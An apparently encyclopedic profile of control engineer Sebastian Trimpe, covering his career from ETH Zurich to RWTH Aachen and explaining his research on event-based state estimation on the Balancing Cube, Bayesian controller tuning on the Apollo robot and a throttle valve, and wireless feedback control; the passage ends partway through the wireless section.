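# Sebastian Trimpe: career and research from ETH Zurich to RWTH Aachen

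## Posts, training and the field he works in

Sebastian Trimpe is a German control engineer. He holds a chair at RWTH Aachen University and runs the associated Institute for Data Science in Mechanical Engineering. Control engineers make a machine behave as intended by measuring what it is doing and correcting it, often many times a second. Trimpe combines control engineering with machine learning, and has spent most of his career studying how a physical machine, such as a robot or a car, can learn from data and still be reliable. In Cyber Valley's *Sebastian Trimpe appointed full professor at RWTH Aachen University*, he calls the subject "machine learning for machines".

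A machine that learns by trying things can break in the process. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Research Overview* of Trimpe's former group lists further difficulties. Researchers cannot sample a physical machine at will, so the data sets stay fairly small and imperfect. Sensor data arrive continuously, and the on-board computer that has to learn from them often has limited computing power. Standard machine-learning methods also tend to lack guarantees, meaning properties proved to hold under stated assumptions.

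### From Hamburg to Stuttgart

Trimpe studied at Hamburg University of Technology from 2002 to 2007 on a scholarship from the German National Academic Foundation. He received a bachelor's degree in general engineering science in 2005, followed in 2007 by a Diplom in electrical engineering and an MBA in technology management. His English-language biographies translate the Diplom as a master's. Some shorter biographies omit the MBA, but it appears in both *Sebastian Trimpe*, from the European AI researchers' network ELLIS, and *Learning controllers for machines* (2025), Stanford University's notice of a talk he gave there. He also spent eight months of 2007 as a research scholar at the University of California at Berkeley.

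Trimpe received his doctorate in 2013 from the Institute for Dynamic Systems and Control at ETH Zurich. Raffaello D'Andrea supervised him there, and he worked on the Balancing Cube, which stands on one corner by moving six rotating arms. His work on learning seems to have come later. He visited the California Institute of Technology near the end of his doctorate, and the abstract of his seminar, in Murray Wiki's *Sebastian Trimpe, September 2012* (2012), covered estimation and ways to reduce communication between the cube's arms, but not learning.

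| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | B.Sc., general engineering science | Hamburg University of Technology |
| 2007 | Dipl.-Ing., electrical engineering; MBA, technology management | Hamburg University of Technology |
| 2007 | Research scholar for eight months | University of California at Berkeley |
| 2013 | Doctorate, dynamic systems and control | ETH Zurich |
| Late 2013 | Scientist, later group leader, Autonomous Motion department | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen |
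| February 2018 | Head of the Intelligent Control Systems group | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Stuttgart |
| May 2020 | Full professor and head of institute | RWTH Aachen University |
| 2023 | One of two executive directors | RWTH Center for Artificial Intelligence |

At the end of 2013 he joined the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, where he worked in Stefan Schaal's Autonomous Motion department, first as a scientist and then as a group leader. On 1 February 2018 he moved to the institute's Stuttgart site to lead what Cyber Valley counts as its first independent research group.

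Cyber Valley, a research consortium in the south-west German state of Baden-Württemberg, describes itself as Europe's largest for artificial intelligence. When Trimpe moved to Aachen, its partners were the Max Planck institute, the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, the Fraunhofer society for applied research, the state government and seven companies. The consortium also has independent groups, in which young scientists run their own research programmes. Earlier, they would have worked in a director's department. Michael J. Black, then the consortium's spokesperson, said its core mission was to train future scientific leaders, whether they went on to universities, industry or their own companies.

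Trimpe's group, Intelligent Control Systems, got most of its funding from Cyber Valley and quickly grew to around eight doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, plus students and interns. It worked on learning controllers with guarantees and on teams of machines that share information over a network. Both lines of work dealt with scarce data, computing power or radio bandwidth.

### The Aachen chair and the AI Center

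Trimpe became a professor at RWTH Aachen in May 2020. His later biographies all give that month, and the university library's entry for his chair, *Lehrstuhl für Data Science im Maschinenbau*, dates from 14 May 2020. His former employer, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, announced on 10 July that he had recently taken on the chair, in *Sebastian Trimpe appointed full professor at RWTH Aachen University* (2020). The institute's one-sentence notice *Sebastian Trimpe becomes Full Professor at RWTH Aachen* (2020) carries the date 1 September 2020, but this is probably only the date of the notice.

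The chair is a W3 post, the highest grade of German professorship; the Stuttgart position had been a W2. Trimpe kept the Stuttgart group as a secondary post while he built a new institute in Aachen. According to the 2020 announcement, the transition would take place over the following year, but the agreed end date was April 2022. Several researchers moved with him from Stuttgart and became the core of the Aachen institute.

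The institute belongs to the Faculty of Mechanical Engineering, but its research extends beyond that field. Its publications from 2025 and 2026 cover neural networks that learn the dynamics of robots, machine learning spread over very low-power devices, and the forces in a metal-cutting process. In a talk at Stanford in February 2025, Trimpe arranged the research on learning controllers by how much structure each method assumes. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, assumes the least. In imitation, the next method, a network learns to reproduce the decisions of a controller that works out good actions by optimization. The most structured approach keeps a conventional controller and uses an algorithm to tune its settings. He illustrated the three with experiments on unicycle robots, quadcopters and cars. The institute also publishes code for its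 papers. Its public collection, *Data Science in Mechanical Engineering (DSME)* at RWTH Aachen University, held 35 repositories in May 2024.

Trimpe is also a founding director of the RWTH Center for Artificial Intelligence, usually called the AI Center, and has been one of its two executive directors since 2023, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Sebastian Trimpe*. The other appears to be Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who holds a Humboldt professorship in AI. RWTH Aachen University (2025) named Hoos as the center's director in a September press kit.

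Trimpe is probably still an executive director of the RWTH Center for Artificial Intelligence in late 2026. In March 2026 the university's staff directory listed five professors at the center: Hoos, Trimpe, Gerhard Lakemeyer, Bastian Leibe and Wil van der Aalst. By July it listed only Hoos and Trimpe, as would be expected if the two were still the executive directors, but the directory doesn't give titles of office. There is less doubt about his professorship, since the institute was still adding new preprints to the library's list in July 2026.

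The center is administratively part of the computer science faculty. Besides doing research, it runs public events, including the AI Weeks of 2023 and 2025. Its directors also take part in what the state government calls the move from coal to AI in the Rhineland mining region, according to the center's February newsletter (RWTH AI Center, 2026). In March 2026 the state's science minister, Ina Brandes, announced up to €180 million for a new computer science building that will also house the center. The building will have room for about 400 staff and nearly 5,000 students, according to the center's April newsletter (RWTH AI Center, 2026). Two months later, eight institutions in the region, including RWTH, founded a regional unit of the ELLIS network. idw's *ELLIS Approves New AI Unit in NRW* (2026) lists the AI Center among the existing bodies the unit builds on.

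### Feedback, state and stability

All the systems Trimpe works on contain a feedback loop. Sensors measure what the machine and its surroundings are doing, an algorithm computes the next action, motors or other actuators carry it out, and the sensors measure again. Cars that keep their distance from the vehicle ahead and air conditioners that hold a room at a set temperature work this way.

The algorithm needs the machine's state, the set of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. For a robot balancing a rod, the state must include both the rod's angle and its speed of rotation, because an upright rod that is already swinging fast will fall. Sensors rarely measure all these numbers, and their measurements are noisy.

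A state estimator uses a model of the machine to predict the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. How far it moves depends on how uncertain each of the two is. If the model predicts an angle of 10 degrees, the sensor shows 12, and both are equally uncertain, the best estimate is 11. If the sensor's variance (the usual measure of spread) is three times that of the prediction, the reading gets a quarter of the weight and the estimate is 10.5. The Kalman filter, which Trimpe used on the cube, does this calculation at every step for all the state variables together.

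Stability is the property that a disturbed system returns to its intended condition or stays near it. A single number is enough to show how feedback creates it. Let *e* be the error, the distance between where the machine is and where it should be, and suppose that without control the error grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. An error of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and after ten steps it is above 6. Now a controller measures the error at each step and subtracts half of it:

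next error = 1.2*e* − 0.5*e* = 0.7*e*

The error now shrinks by 30% per step, so less than 3% of it is left after ten steps. The machine itself is unchanged, but together with the controller it forms a stable loop.

A correction that is too strong can make the error grow, as can one that is too weak. If the controller subtracts *k* times the error, the error is multiplied by 1.2 − *k* at each step. It dies out if that factor is between −1 and 1, which means *k* must be between 0.2 and 2.2. With *k* = 0.1, the factor is 1.1 and the error still grows. With *k* = 2.5, the factor is −1.3, and the machine swings from one side of the target to the other, further each time.

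This assumes that the growth factor is 1.2. If an engineer had estimated that value from data and the true factor were 1.6, the same controller, subtracting half the error, would leave a factor of 1.1. The machine would be unstable, even though the proof of stability was correct for 1.2. With *k* = 0.5, the loop is stable only if the true growth factor is below 1.5. A learning controller always has this problem, because what it learns from measurements is never exact. To guarantee stability, engineers have to know how wrong the learned model can be and show that the loop remains stable with an error of that size.

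There remains the choice of *k*. The standard method for linear models, those in which effects stay proportional to causes, is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. It puts a price on deviation and a price on control effort and finds the correction that makes the total bill smallest over all future steps. Writing *u* for the correction, it minimises the sum of

*q e*² + *r u*²

where *q* and *r* are the two prices. In the example, equal prices lead to *k* ≈ 0.79, and the error falls to about 0.41 of its size at each step. If effort costs ten times as much as deviation, the best *k* drops to about 0.49, close to the half in the example. For a machine with many state variables the prices and the gain *k* become matrices, and the calculation remains routine. What the method cannot supply is the prices. Someone has to choose them, and a choice that looks sensible on paper can make a real robot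 shake.

### Learning from few trials

Nearly every controller has tuning parameters that somebody must set by experiment. The PID controller, the common type in industry, reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. According to studies cited in the summary of Trimpe's DFG project, *Bayesian Optimization with Partial and Dynamic Observations (ParDyBO)*, up to 32% of industrial PID controllers perform only fairly or poorly. (The DFG, or Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, is Germany's main public funder of basic research.) Learning-based methods also have parameters that need tuning.

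Bayesian optimization automates the tuning and is designed to need few trials, because each trial takes time and wears a real machine. The engineer first defines a score for good behaviour. The machine then runs once with some controller setting, and a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, uses the result to predict the scores of untried settings. The Gaussian process is based on the assumption that similar settings tend to give similar scores. For every setting, it gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty, which widens with distance from past trials.

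A second ingredient, the acquisition function, turns these predictions into a choice. Suppose the model predicts a score of 8 for setting A, give or take 1, and a score of 7 for setting B, give or take 3. One common kind of rule adds the margin to the prediction. It gets 9 for A and 10 for B, and so tries B, which looks worse on average but might turn out much better. The outcome narrows the margins around B, and the next round starts from an improved model. (Safe Bayesian optimization, a main subject of the Aachen research, would look at B's lower end of 4 and refuse the trial if the score must never fall below 5.)

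The third ingredient, the observation model, gets less attention. It describes how a trial's result relates to the score one wants to know. Almost all methods treat the result as a single noisy number, read at the end of the trial. In practice, a score is often a sum of several terms, and a trial takes time. ParDyBO, the project described in the DFG summary, aims to use both facts, with algorithms that decide which terms are worth measuring and others that forecast how a running trial will end.

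The second idea already exists in a simpler form. In *Early Stopping Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (2025), Stenger, Scheurenberg and colleagues, including Trimpe, cut a trial short once the setting was clearly poor. For example, there is little point in finishing a trial if the machine starts to oscillate strongly at the beginning. An interrupted trial yields only part of a score, which ordinary Bayesian optimization cannot use directly, so the paper offers three heuristics, or rules of thumb, for handling it. This leaves room for the newer project to add an explicit model of how a trial unfolds.

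### Current grants

ParDyBO has run since 2025 with Trimpe as the only applicant. In February 2026, the DFG's project database listed it as one of three current projects under his name, at the Institute for Data Science in Mechanical Engineering. He is also the only applicant for the second, CoLearnMech, which is subtitled "Co-design of learning and mechatronics for fast reflexive robotics". Its premise is that a robot's body and the algorithm that moves it should be designed together, whereas the usual practice is to build the body first.

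In the third project, Trimpe is studying fine blanking, a precise way of punching parts out of sheet metal, with Thomas Bergs and Peer Kröger. They aim to learn from process data which features of the tool cause which effects. The project belongs to a DFG priority programme, which funds separate teams on a common theme. The University of Stuttgart's *Working Groups* lists Trimpe and Barbara Hammer as heads of the working group on explainable AI in a programme that is very probably this one, because Bergs and Kröger head other groups there.

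DFG's *Professor Dr. Sebastian Trimpe* also lists him as a participating researcher in two larger Aachen projects led by others: UNRAVEL, a doctoral training group on uncertainty and randomness in algorithms, verification and logic, and the Internet of Sustainable Production, a research cluster on manufacturing. He held his one completed grant in the database, on event-based wireless control, jointly with Marco Zimmerling. In this approach, machines send a measurement only when the receiver could not have predicted it closely enough, an idea that goes back to the cube in Zurich.

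## Doctoral work at ETH Zurich: a theorem tested on a balancing cube

The Balancing Cube is an aluminium frame, 1.2 metres along each edge, that can balance on any of its edges or corners. It stands about two metres tall on a corner. Raffaello D'Andrea, Trimpe and Matt Donovan created it at ETH Zurich. They took the idea from a Cirque du Soleil performance in which acrobats hold one another in balance, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Amazing Robotic Sculpture Balances Itself on One Corner*. Each of the six faces has a rotating arm inside it. Together, the arms keep the cube from tipping over by shifting its centre of mass and pushing back against the frame as they turn.

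Each arm has its own computer, battery, motor and sensors, and computes its own next movement without a central computer. The experiments in *An Experimental Demonstration of a Distributed and Event-Based State Estimation Algorithm* (Trimpe and D'Andrea, 2011) used two sensors per arm: an encoder, which measures the arm's angle relative to the frame, and a gyroscope, which measures how fast the cube is tipping. An arm's computer can work out the cube's position from these sensors, but it needs messages to learn the angles of the other five arms. All six computers share a bus, a cable network on which every message reaches every computer.

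In his doctoral thesis, *Distributed and Event-based State Estimation and Control* (2013), Trimpe looked for ways to keep the cube balanced with less communication than the obvious arrangement, in which every arm broadcasts every reading at every step. The cube's bus could carry all the data within a single step, but the cube was a test bed for machines that share a network with other users, where each unsent message leaves room for other data.

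The idea of sending only what a model fails to predict predates Trimpe's work. Trimpe and D'Andrea credit Yook, Tilbury and Soparkar, who proposed such a scheme in 2002, and later papers by Xu and Hespanha. In 2011 Trimpe and D'Andrea showed that the method worked on the cube, but offered no theoretical analysis. A year later Trimpe simplified it and proved a bound on how much accuracy it can lose.

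### The sending rule

Trimpe (2012), in *Event-Based State Estimation with Switching Static-Gain Observers*, put the same state estimator on every arm's computer. At each time step, every computer does the following:

1. It predicts the new state from the previous estimate, the motor commands and a model of the cube. From the state it predicts what its own sensors should show.
2. It reads the sensors and compares the readings with the predictions.
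3. It broadcasts a reading if the prediction missed by at least a set threshold, *δ*. Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. It corrects its estimate with whatever readings went out on the bus. If none went out, the prediction becomes the new estimate.

All six computers start from the same estimate and apply the same corrections, so their estimates should always agree. Each arm's computer can therefore predict its own reading just as the others would, and can tell without communicating whether they need the actual reading. For this to work, each computer must leave its own unsent readings out of the shared estimate.

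In symbols, the computer sends the reading *yᵢ* of sensor *i* whenever

‖*yᵢ* − *Cᵢx̌*‖ ≥ *δᵢ*

Here *x̌* is the predicted state, *Cᵢ* converts a state into the reading that sensor *i* should give, and the double bars stand for size (for a single number, its absolute value). Each sensor has its own threshold *δᵢ*. With a threshold of zero, the computer sends everything. Raising it reduces traffic but worsens the estimate.

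### The bound and its proof

Trimpe compared this estimator with one that receives every reading at every step. He proved that if both start from the same value, the gap between their estimates never exceeds

*m*/(1 − *ρ*) · ‖*L*‖ · ‖*δ*‖

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *L* is the estimator's gain, which sets how far it moves its estimate in response to a missed prediction.
- *δ* is the list of all the thresholds. If size means the largest entry, ‖*δ*‖ is simply the largest threshold.
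- *ρ* is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It describes how fast errors die out in the estimator that receives everything.
- *m* allows for errors that grow for a while before they shrink. After *k* steps, an error is at most *mρᵏ* times its original size.

The proof starts by subtracting one estimator's equations from the other's. At each step, the old gap shrinks just as an error in the full estimator would, and unsent readings add to it because only the full estimator could use them. Every unsent reading missed its prediction by less than the threshold, or the computer would have sent it, so each step adds at most ‖*L*‖ · ‖*δ*‖. Older additions have shrunk by factors of *ρ*, *ρ*² and so on, and the sum 1 + *ρ* + *ρ*² + … equals 1/(1 − *ρ*).

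A machine with a single state variable makes this concrete. Suppose that its error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step without control, that the estimator moves halfway towards each reading (a gain of 0.5), and that the threshold is 0.1. Subtracting the equations gives

new gap = 0.6 × old gap + 0.5 × unsent miss

The 0.6 is the growth factor of 1.2 multiplied by the half of the error that remains after a correction, so *ρ* = 0.6 and *m* = 1. A miss that isn't sent is below 0.1, so each step adds at most 0.05. Starting from zero, the gap is at most 0.05 after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.098 after three, and it never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.6) = 0.125. Halving the threshold would halve this limit.

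The theorem holds without any limit on noise or disturbances. If something shoves the machine, the prediction is far off, so the reading is sent and both estimators use it. Without this sending rule, the estimate could drift, because the estimator keeps switching between sets of readings, and some sets contain too little information about the state to prevent drift. Switching can also make an estimator unstable even when it is stable with each set separately.

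The bound covers only the distance between two estimates, and the full estimator's own error comes on top of that. The 2012 paper also did not prove that the cube would stay up when the arms used these estimates for control, so Trimpe relied on the experiment to show this.

### Two three-minute runs

The cube balanced on one edge, where it can tip only forwards or backwards. Its state then consists of eight numbers: the six arm angles, the cube's angle and its rotation speed. The computers read 12 sensors and updated the motor commands every 16.6 milliseconds. Each arm computed its commands with an LQR controller. Trimpe set the gyroscope threshold at 0.004 radians per second, roughly one standard deviation of the sensor's noise, and the encoder threshold at 0.008 radians, a little under half a degree.

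He made one three-minute run with full communication and one with the sending rule. Sensor traffic fell to 22.1% of the full amount, while the root-mean-square state error rose from 0.183 to 0.206, an increase of about 13%.

Most of the saving came from the encoders. None of them sent more than 2.4% of its readings, and four sent practically none. A fast local controller keeps each arm turning at the commanded speed, so the other computers can calculate its angle from the commands. The two encoders that sent the most were on the arms that moved most and were most affected by play in their gears, which the model left out. The gyroscopes, which measure the tipping that the arms have to counteract, sent between 38% and 47% of their readings.

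In another run, someone pushed one arm out of place, and its encoder sent more readings for as long as the push lasted. Trimpe also calculated a theoretical bound of 0.1162 for this run, and the plotted gaps for that arm and for the cube stayed well below it. He attributes the difference to the step in the proof that reduces a system with many variables to the two numbers *m* and *ρ*. The cube's slowest-shrinking estimation error keeps 93.6% of its size from one step to the next, so the factor 1/(1 − *ρ*) is nearly 16, compared with 2.5 in the single-variable example. The theorem therefore guarantees that the cube's gap has a limit, but gives a poor estimate of its actual size.

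Trimpe's doctoral research also covered variance-based triggering, in which a computer sends a reading when the calculated uncertainty of its prediction grows too large. This uncertainty doesn't depend on the sensor readings, so an engineer can usually work out the sending times in advance, but such a schedule could not have responded to the push. In simulations, the sending times typically settled into a repeating pattern. Trimpe proved conditions for this with one sensor and one state variable, according to his seminar abstract on Murray Wiki.

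### What the arms still had to send

The figure of 0.221 covers only sensor readings. The theorem also requires every computer to know all the motor commands, so each arm broadcast its command at every step. If each reading and command counts as one message, sending all 12 readings and 6 commands takes 18 messages per step. The sending rule cut the readings to an average of 2.65, which reduced the total to 8.65 messages. That is a reduction of about 52%, compared with 78% for the readings alone.

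In the 2011 version, the arms did not need to exchange commands, because each computer used its own estimates to calculate what all six should be. This took more computing power, since each arm ran two Kalman filters, one using only broadcast data and the other also using the arm's own readings.

| | 2011 version | 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of event-based run | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
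| Encoder threshold | 0.02 rad | 0.008 rad |
| Gyroscope threshold | 0.01 rad/s | 0.004 rad/s |
| Sensor traffic, as a share of full communication | 0.060 | 0.221 |
| State error with full communication | 0.192 | 0.183 |
| State error with the sending rule | 0.285 | 0.206 |
| Motor commands sent | None | All, at every step |
| Proven bound | No | Yes |

Trimpe warns against using the results to judge which method is better, because he chose different design parameters for the two. The thresholds in 2011 were 2.5 times as high, which probably explains much of the difference in traffic and error.

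A single run per method is enough to show that the cube can balance for three minutes with less than a quarter of the sensor traffic. Chance is also unlikely to explain so large a drop, averaged over more than 10,000 time steps. The 13% increase in error is less certain, because a single run can't show how much the error varies between runs under the same settings. The error measure also combines the angles of the arms with the movement of the cube, so it doesn't show how much more the cube itself wobbled. The runs provide little evidence about rare failures, because they lasted only three minutes and used a reliable cable.

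### When a message gets lost

The main weakness of the 2012 proof is that it assumes all the computers hold exactly the same estimate. A single lost message or a small rounding difference violates this assumption. In *Stability Analysis of Distributed Event-Based State Estimation* (2014), Trimpe called the assumption unrealistic and showed that violating it can have serious consequences.

If a reading reaches four of the other arms but not the fifth, the fifth arm's estimate will differ from the rest. The sending rule doesn't correct this, because each computer compares its readings only with its own prediction. If that prediction is good, the computer sends nothing, however far off the fifth arm's estimate is. In the single-variable example, the disagreement grows by 20% at every step without a message, so ten of these steps turn a difference of 0.01 into 0.06. A message that reaches every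 arm shrinks the disagreement, but nothing guarantees that messages will come often enough.

Trimpe tested this by simulating a simplified version of the cube, an upright pendulum that two rotating arms keep balanced. The network lost 5% of the measurements sent between the arms. The two estimates drifted apart, and the pendulum fell.

His repair is a periodic reset, in which all the computers broadcast their estimates and replace them with the average. In the simulation they did this every two seconds (200 steps), and the pendulum stayed up. Over 1,000 simulated runs of five minutes each, average traffic was 15.8% of full communication, compared with 14.5% on a perfect network without resets. The estimation errors were at most about 4% larger. Trimpe also proved that with resets both the estimates and the machine's state stay within limits, which the 2012 paper had left open.

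This proof requires the disturbances that make the estimates differ to be bounded. Trimpe could not establish that for lost messages, although the method worked despite them in the simulation. The proof also assumes that no data is lost during a reset, and it still requires every computer to have all the motor commands.

*Event-based State Estimation* (Trimpe, 2017) addresses the last condition. In its method, an arm broadcasts its command only when the command has changed by at least a threshold since the last broadcast. Until then, the other arms use the old value. The article also gives a mathematical test for whether the estimates will stay close together without resets. Only a machine that is stable without control can pass this test, so the cube cannot.

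A computer that receives no message still can't determine whether the sender had none to send or the message was lost. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Distributed Estimation with Event-triggered Communication and Packet Loss*, call this the main challenge in a related estimation problem. This ambiguity also matters for the wireless networks Trimpe later worked on.

### Two prizes

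The 2011 paper won the Interactive Paper Prize at that year's World Congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) in Milan. According to IFAC's *Congress Prizes*, the award is for the best interactive paper or poster. The Max Planck institute's publication record for Trimpe and D'Andrea includes the note "top out of 450", presumably the number of interactive papers. The prize was for the experimental demonstration, which came a year before Trimpe published the theorem.

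In 2014 he received the Klaus Tschira Award for Understandable Science in the computer science category. The award is for young scientists who have written an outstanding doctoral thesis and can explain it to the general public in an article of about three pages. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2014) reported that 170 people had applied and that each of the six winners received €5,000. Trimpe's article, *Wenn es was zu sagen gibt* ("When there is something to say", 2014), appeared that November in the German popular science magazine *Bild der Wissenschaft*.

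## Experiments on robots and wireless networks at the Max Planck Institute

Trimpe designed the cube's controllers in advance, and they did not improve with use. In 2014 he, D'Andrea and two colleagues presented a self-tuning LQR controller, which adjusted its settings from one experiment to the next. They tested it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if something keeps moving its base. At the Max Planck Institute he continued to work on learning from a few trials on a real machine and on control over networks that lose messages.

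### Apollo learns to balance a pole

In 2016, two years before he had his own group, Trimpe and four colleagues in Tübingen used Bayesian optimization to teach the humanoid robot Apollo to balance a pole. The pole sat on a hinge and could tip in one direction only. Apollo kept it upright by accelerating its hand back and forth with a seven-joint arm, while a camera system tracked the pole's angle.

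An LQR controller is the best possible one only if the linear model behind it is exact, and a model of a real robot never is. Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, therefore used two sets of weights (the prices on deviation and effort). One set stayed fixed and served to score each trial. The algorithm varied the other set, which served only to calculate the controller. A trial went as follows:

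1. The algorithm picked a set of design weights.
2. The standard LQR calculation turned them into gains, the numbers by which the controller multiplies each part of the state.
3. Apollo balanced the pole for two minutes.
4. The computer calculated the cost from the recording, leaving out the first 30 seconds. A lower cost was better.

The algorithm could have searched for the gains directly, but every LQR controller stabilises at least the model it comes from, with some margin for error, so tuning the weights avoids testing gains that fail even in the model. There can also be fewer weights than gains. A machine with 30 state variables and 12 motors has 360 gains, but only 42 weights if each variable and each motor gets one. This mattered less for the pole, which needed only four gains, and the team tuned either two or four weights.

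### How Entropy Search picks a trial

The algorithm was Entropy Search, which Hennig and Schuler had published in 2012. It picks the trial that will reveal most about where the best setting lies, whereas many other forms of Bayesian optimization pick one that is likely to score well.

It starts from the Gaussian process and calculates, for each setting, the probability *p* that this setting is the best one. It then measures how far these probabilities are from complete ignorance, in which every setting has the same probability *b*:

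*H* = sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*b*)

If four settings each have a 25% chance of being the best, *H* is zero. If one setting's chance rises to 70% and the others fall to 10%, *H* is about 0.64, and if one is certain to be the best, *H* is 2. For each possible trial, the algorithm estimates how much *H* would rise on average over the results that are likely under the Gaussian process. It runs the trial with the largest expected rise, even if that trial will probably score badly. These calculations took several seconds, which was short compared with a two-minute trial.

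The simpler 2014 method changed all the weights slightly at once, used the costs of a few trials to estimate roughly which direction would lower the cost, and took a step that way. It made little use of older trials and could get stuck at a setting that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Entropy Search uses every past trial and searches the whole permitted range. Marco and colleagues therefore expected it to need fewer trials, but left a practical comparison with other methods to future work.

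### What the search achieved, and what it was allowed to break

| | Short pole, two weights | Long pole, two weights | Long pole, four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used for the controller | Short pole | Short pole | Short pole |
| Trials chosen before the final result | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| Cost of the first controller | 1.12 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Cost of the tuned controller | 0.76 | 0.059 | 0.040 |

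With the short pole, the team designed the first controller from its best linear model, and tuning still cut the cost by about 32%. This search also had five preliminary trials, which tested the first controller and the four corners of the permitted range.

The long pole was twice as long as the short one, but the team kept the short pole's model to test whether the search would work with a bad model. The first controller could not balance the pole, but after 20 trials the algorithm had found one that could. Tuning four weights lowered the cost by roughly another third, and the four trials after the 46th brought no further gain. The costs for the two poles are not comparable, because a long pole falls more slowly and is easier to balance.

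The team let controllers fail during the search. If the arm accelerated too hard or the hand moved too far, they stopped the trial and gave it a fixed high cost, 3 in the two-weight searches and 5 in the four-weight one. Unstable controllers turned up throughout the four-weight search. Entropy Search therefore suits this kind of prototyping, where only the final controller has to be good, but not a walking robot that has to improve its gait without ever falling.

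The team measured the cost of the first stable controller and of each tuned controller in five runs. With the short pole, the improvement is much larger than the variation between runs. But they reported only one search per case, so it is unclear how often another search would do as well. Five runs are also too few to show much about rare failures. Even a controller that dropped the pole in 45% of all runs would have about a one in twenty chance of five good runs in a row.

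The method also had its own settings, such as the Gaussian process's estimate of how quickly the cost changes with the weights. The team restarted the four-weight search twice to adjust such settings and the cost assigned to a failure.

A year later, Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2017), in *On the Design of LQR Kernels for Efficient Controller Learning*, showed why a standard Gaussian process can struggle here. For a feedback loop with one state variable, a growth factor *a* and a gain *k*, the average LQR cost is

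*v*(*q* + *r k*²) / (1 − (*a* − *k*)²)

where *q* and *r* are again the two prices and *v* is the variance of the random disturbances. With *a* = 0.9 and the other three set to 1, the cost is about 1.5 and barely changes between *k* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.7. It is 2.8 at *k* = 0.1 and 5.3 at *k* = 0, and it grows without limit as *k* approaches −0.1, where the machine becomes unstable. The usual Gaussian process assumes that the cost changes about equally fast everywhere, so it fits this curve badly.

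The 2017 paper built the formula into the Gaussian process. With the correct model, four trials were enough for an almost perfect fit, but the fit got worse when the model was off by about 10%. A more flexible version combined several models. All these tests were simulations, and the paper derived the method only for machines with one state variable.

### A throttle valve in ten trials

The Apollo method was soon used in industry. In 2016, IAV, a German engineering company that develops technology for carmakers, began working with Trimpe on a throttle valve. The valve regulates how much air flows into an engine, and engineers have to retune its controller for every new model. In a 2020 interview with IAV, *We Do Not Want to be Presented with the Finished Solution*, Trimpe said that the work went from first idea to working implementation in less than a year and a half.

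The algorithm, Entropy Search, was the same one that Apollo used, as Cyber Valley says, but the controller it tuned was different. A throttle valve has friction that is hard to model and two springs of different stiffness, so its behaviour changes abruptly as it opens. The controller treats everything its simple model leaves out as one disturbance, estimates that disturbance continuously and cancels it. Entropy Search tuned four numbers: two in the model, one for the speed of the estimator and one for the speed of the controller.

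In *Data-efficient Auto-tuning with Bayesian Optimization*, Marco Neumann-Brosig and colleagues (2018) gave the algorithm ten trials and compared the result with an expert's manual tuning of the valve. In each trial, the valve moved through a two-minute series of jumps to new angles. The algorithm sought to minimize a combination of the average overshoot and the average time the valve took to remove 90% of the error.

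| Tuning method | Time to remove 90% of the error | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, by hand | 67 ms | 0.107° |
| Entropy Search | 53 ms | 0.088° |
| Expected improvement | 56 ms | 0.088° |

The valve also recovered from a disturbance in 77 milliseconds with the Entropy Search settings, compared with 122 with the expert's, although the tuning didn't optimize for disturbance recovery.

The figure of ten trials leaves out ten earlier measurements, which the team used to fit the settings of the Gaussian process. The outcome depended noticeably on those settings. But expected improvement, a more common rule for picking trials, adjusted such settings as it went along and did almost as well, so the extra measurements were probably not essential.

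The engineers knew the valve well enough to give each of the four numbers a range in which no combination could damage the hardware. They had no general proof that the controller would remain stable whatever the model left out. The experiment is good evidence that Bayesian optimization works on a second, very different machine, but people had to choose the controller, the cost function and the ranges again.

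The next project with IAV needed stricter limits. From September 2018, the doctoral student Alexander von Rohr worked on engine controllers that use sensor data to improve themselves. According to Cyber Valley's *Neues Kooperationsprojekt zw. IAV und MPI-IS*, IAV's engineers gave him limits that the engine must not exceed, because a controller that reacts too strongly can overspeed and wreck the engine. Trimpe made the same point in the IAV interview, saying that a computer learning chess can try any move a million times and at worst lose the game, while a robot or a car can injure someone.

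### Feedback over a wireless network

Meanwhile, Trimpe was working with computer scientists at TU Dresden and ETH Zurich on a problem that the cube had not addressed because it used a reliable cable. Radio is cheaper and more flexible, but it loses messages. Over a large area, messages also have to hop from one device to the next, which adds varying delays.

Others had balanced pendulums over a single radio link, with updates every 60 milliseconds or less. Networks with several hops had controlled only slow processes. One adjusted the lighting in a road tunnel every 30 seconds, and another managed the power supply of a data centre at intervals of 20 seconds or more. In *Feedback Control Goes Wireless*, Mager, Baumann and colleagues (2019) reduced the interval to between 20 and 50 milliseconds and proved that the loop was stable.

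The researchers first made the network predictable so that the mathematics could stay fairly simple. Most wireless networks find a route for each message, and the routes can change several times a minute. In this design, every message floods the network. Devices that receive it pass it on at the same time until every device has it, so they don't need routing information. A schedule set in advance gives each message its own time slot. Each device has one processor for the radio and another for control, so neither task delays the other.

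The delay was always two update intervals, with an error of at most 50 millionths of a second. More than 99.9% of messages typically arrive in such a network, and the few losses are nearly independent of one another. The schedule also removes the ambiguity of the event-based methods, because a message that doesn't arrive when it is due must have been lost. However, devices send their messages in every round, whether or not they are needed.

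The controller receives a measurement that is one interval old and sends a command that will take effect one interval later, so it uses its model to predict the state at the time the command takes effect. If a measurement is lost, the controller continues from its last prediction, and if a command is lost, the motor repeats the previous one.

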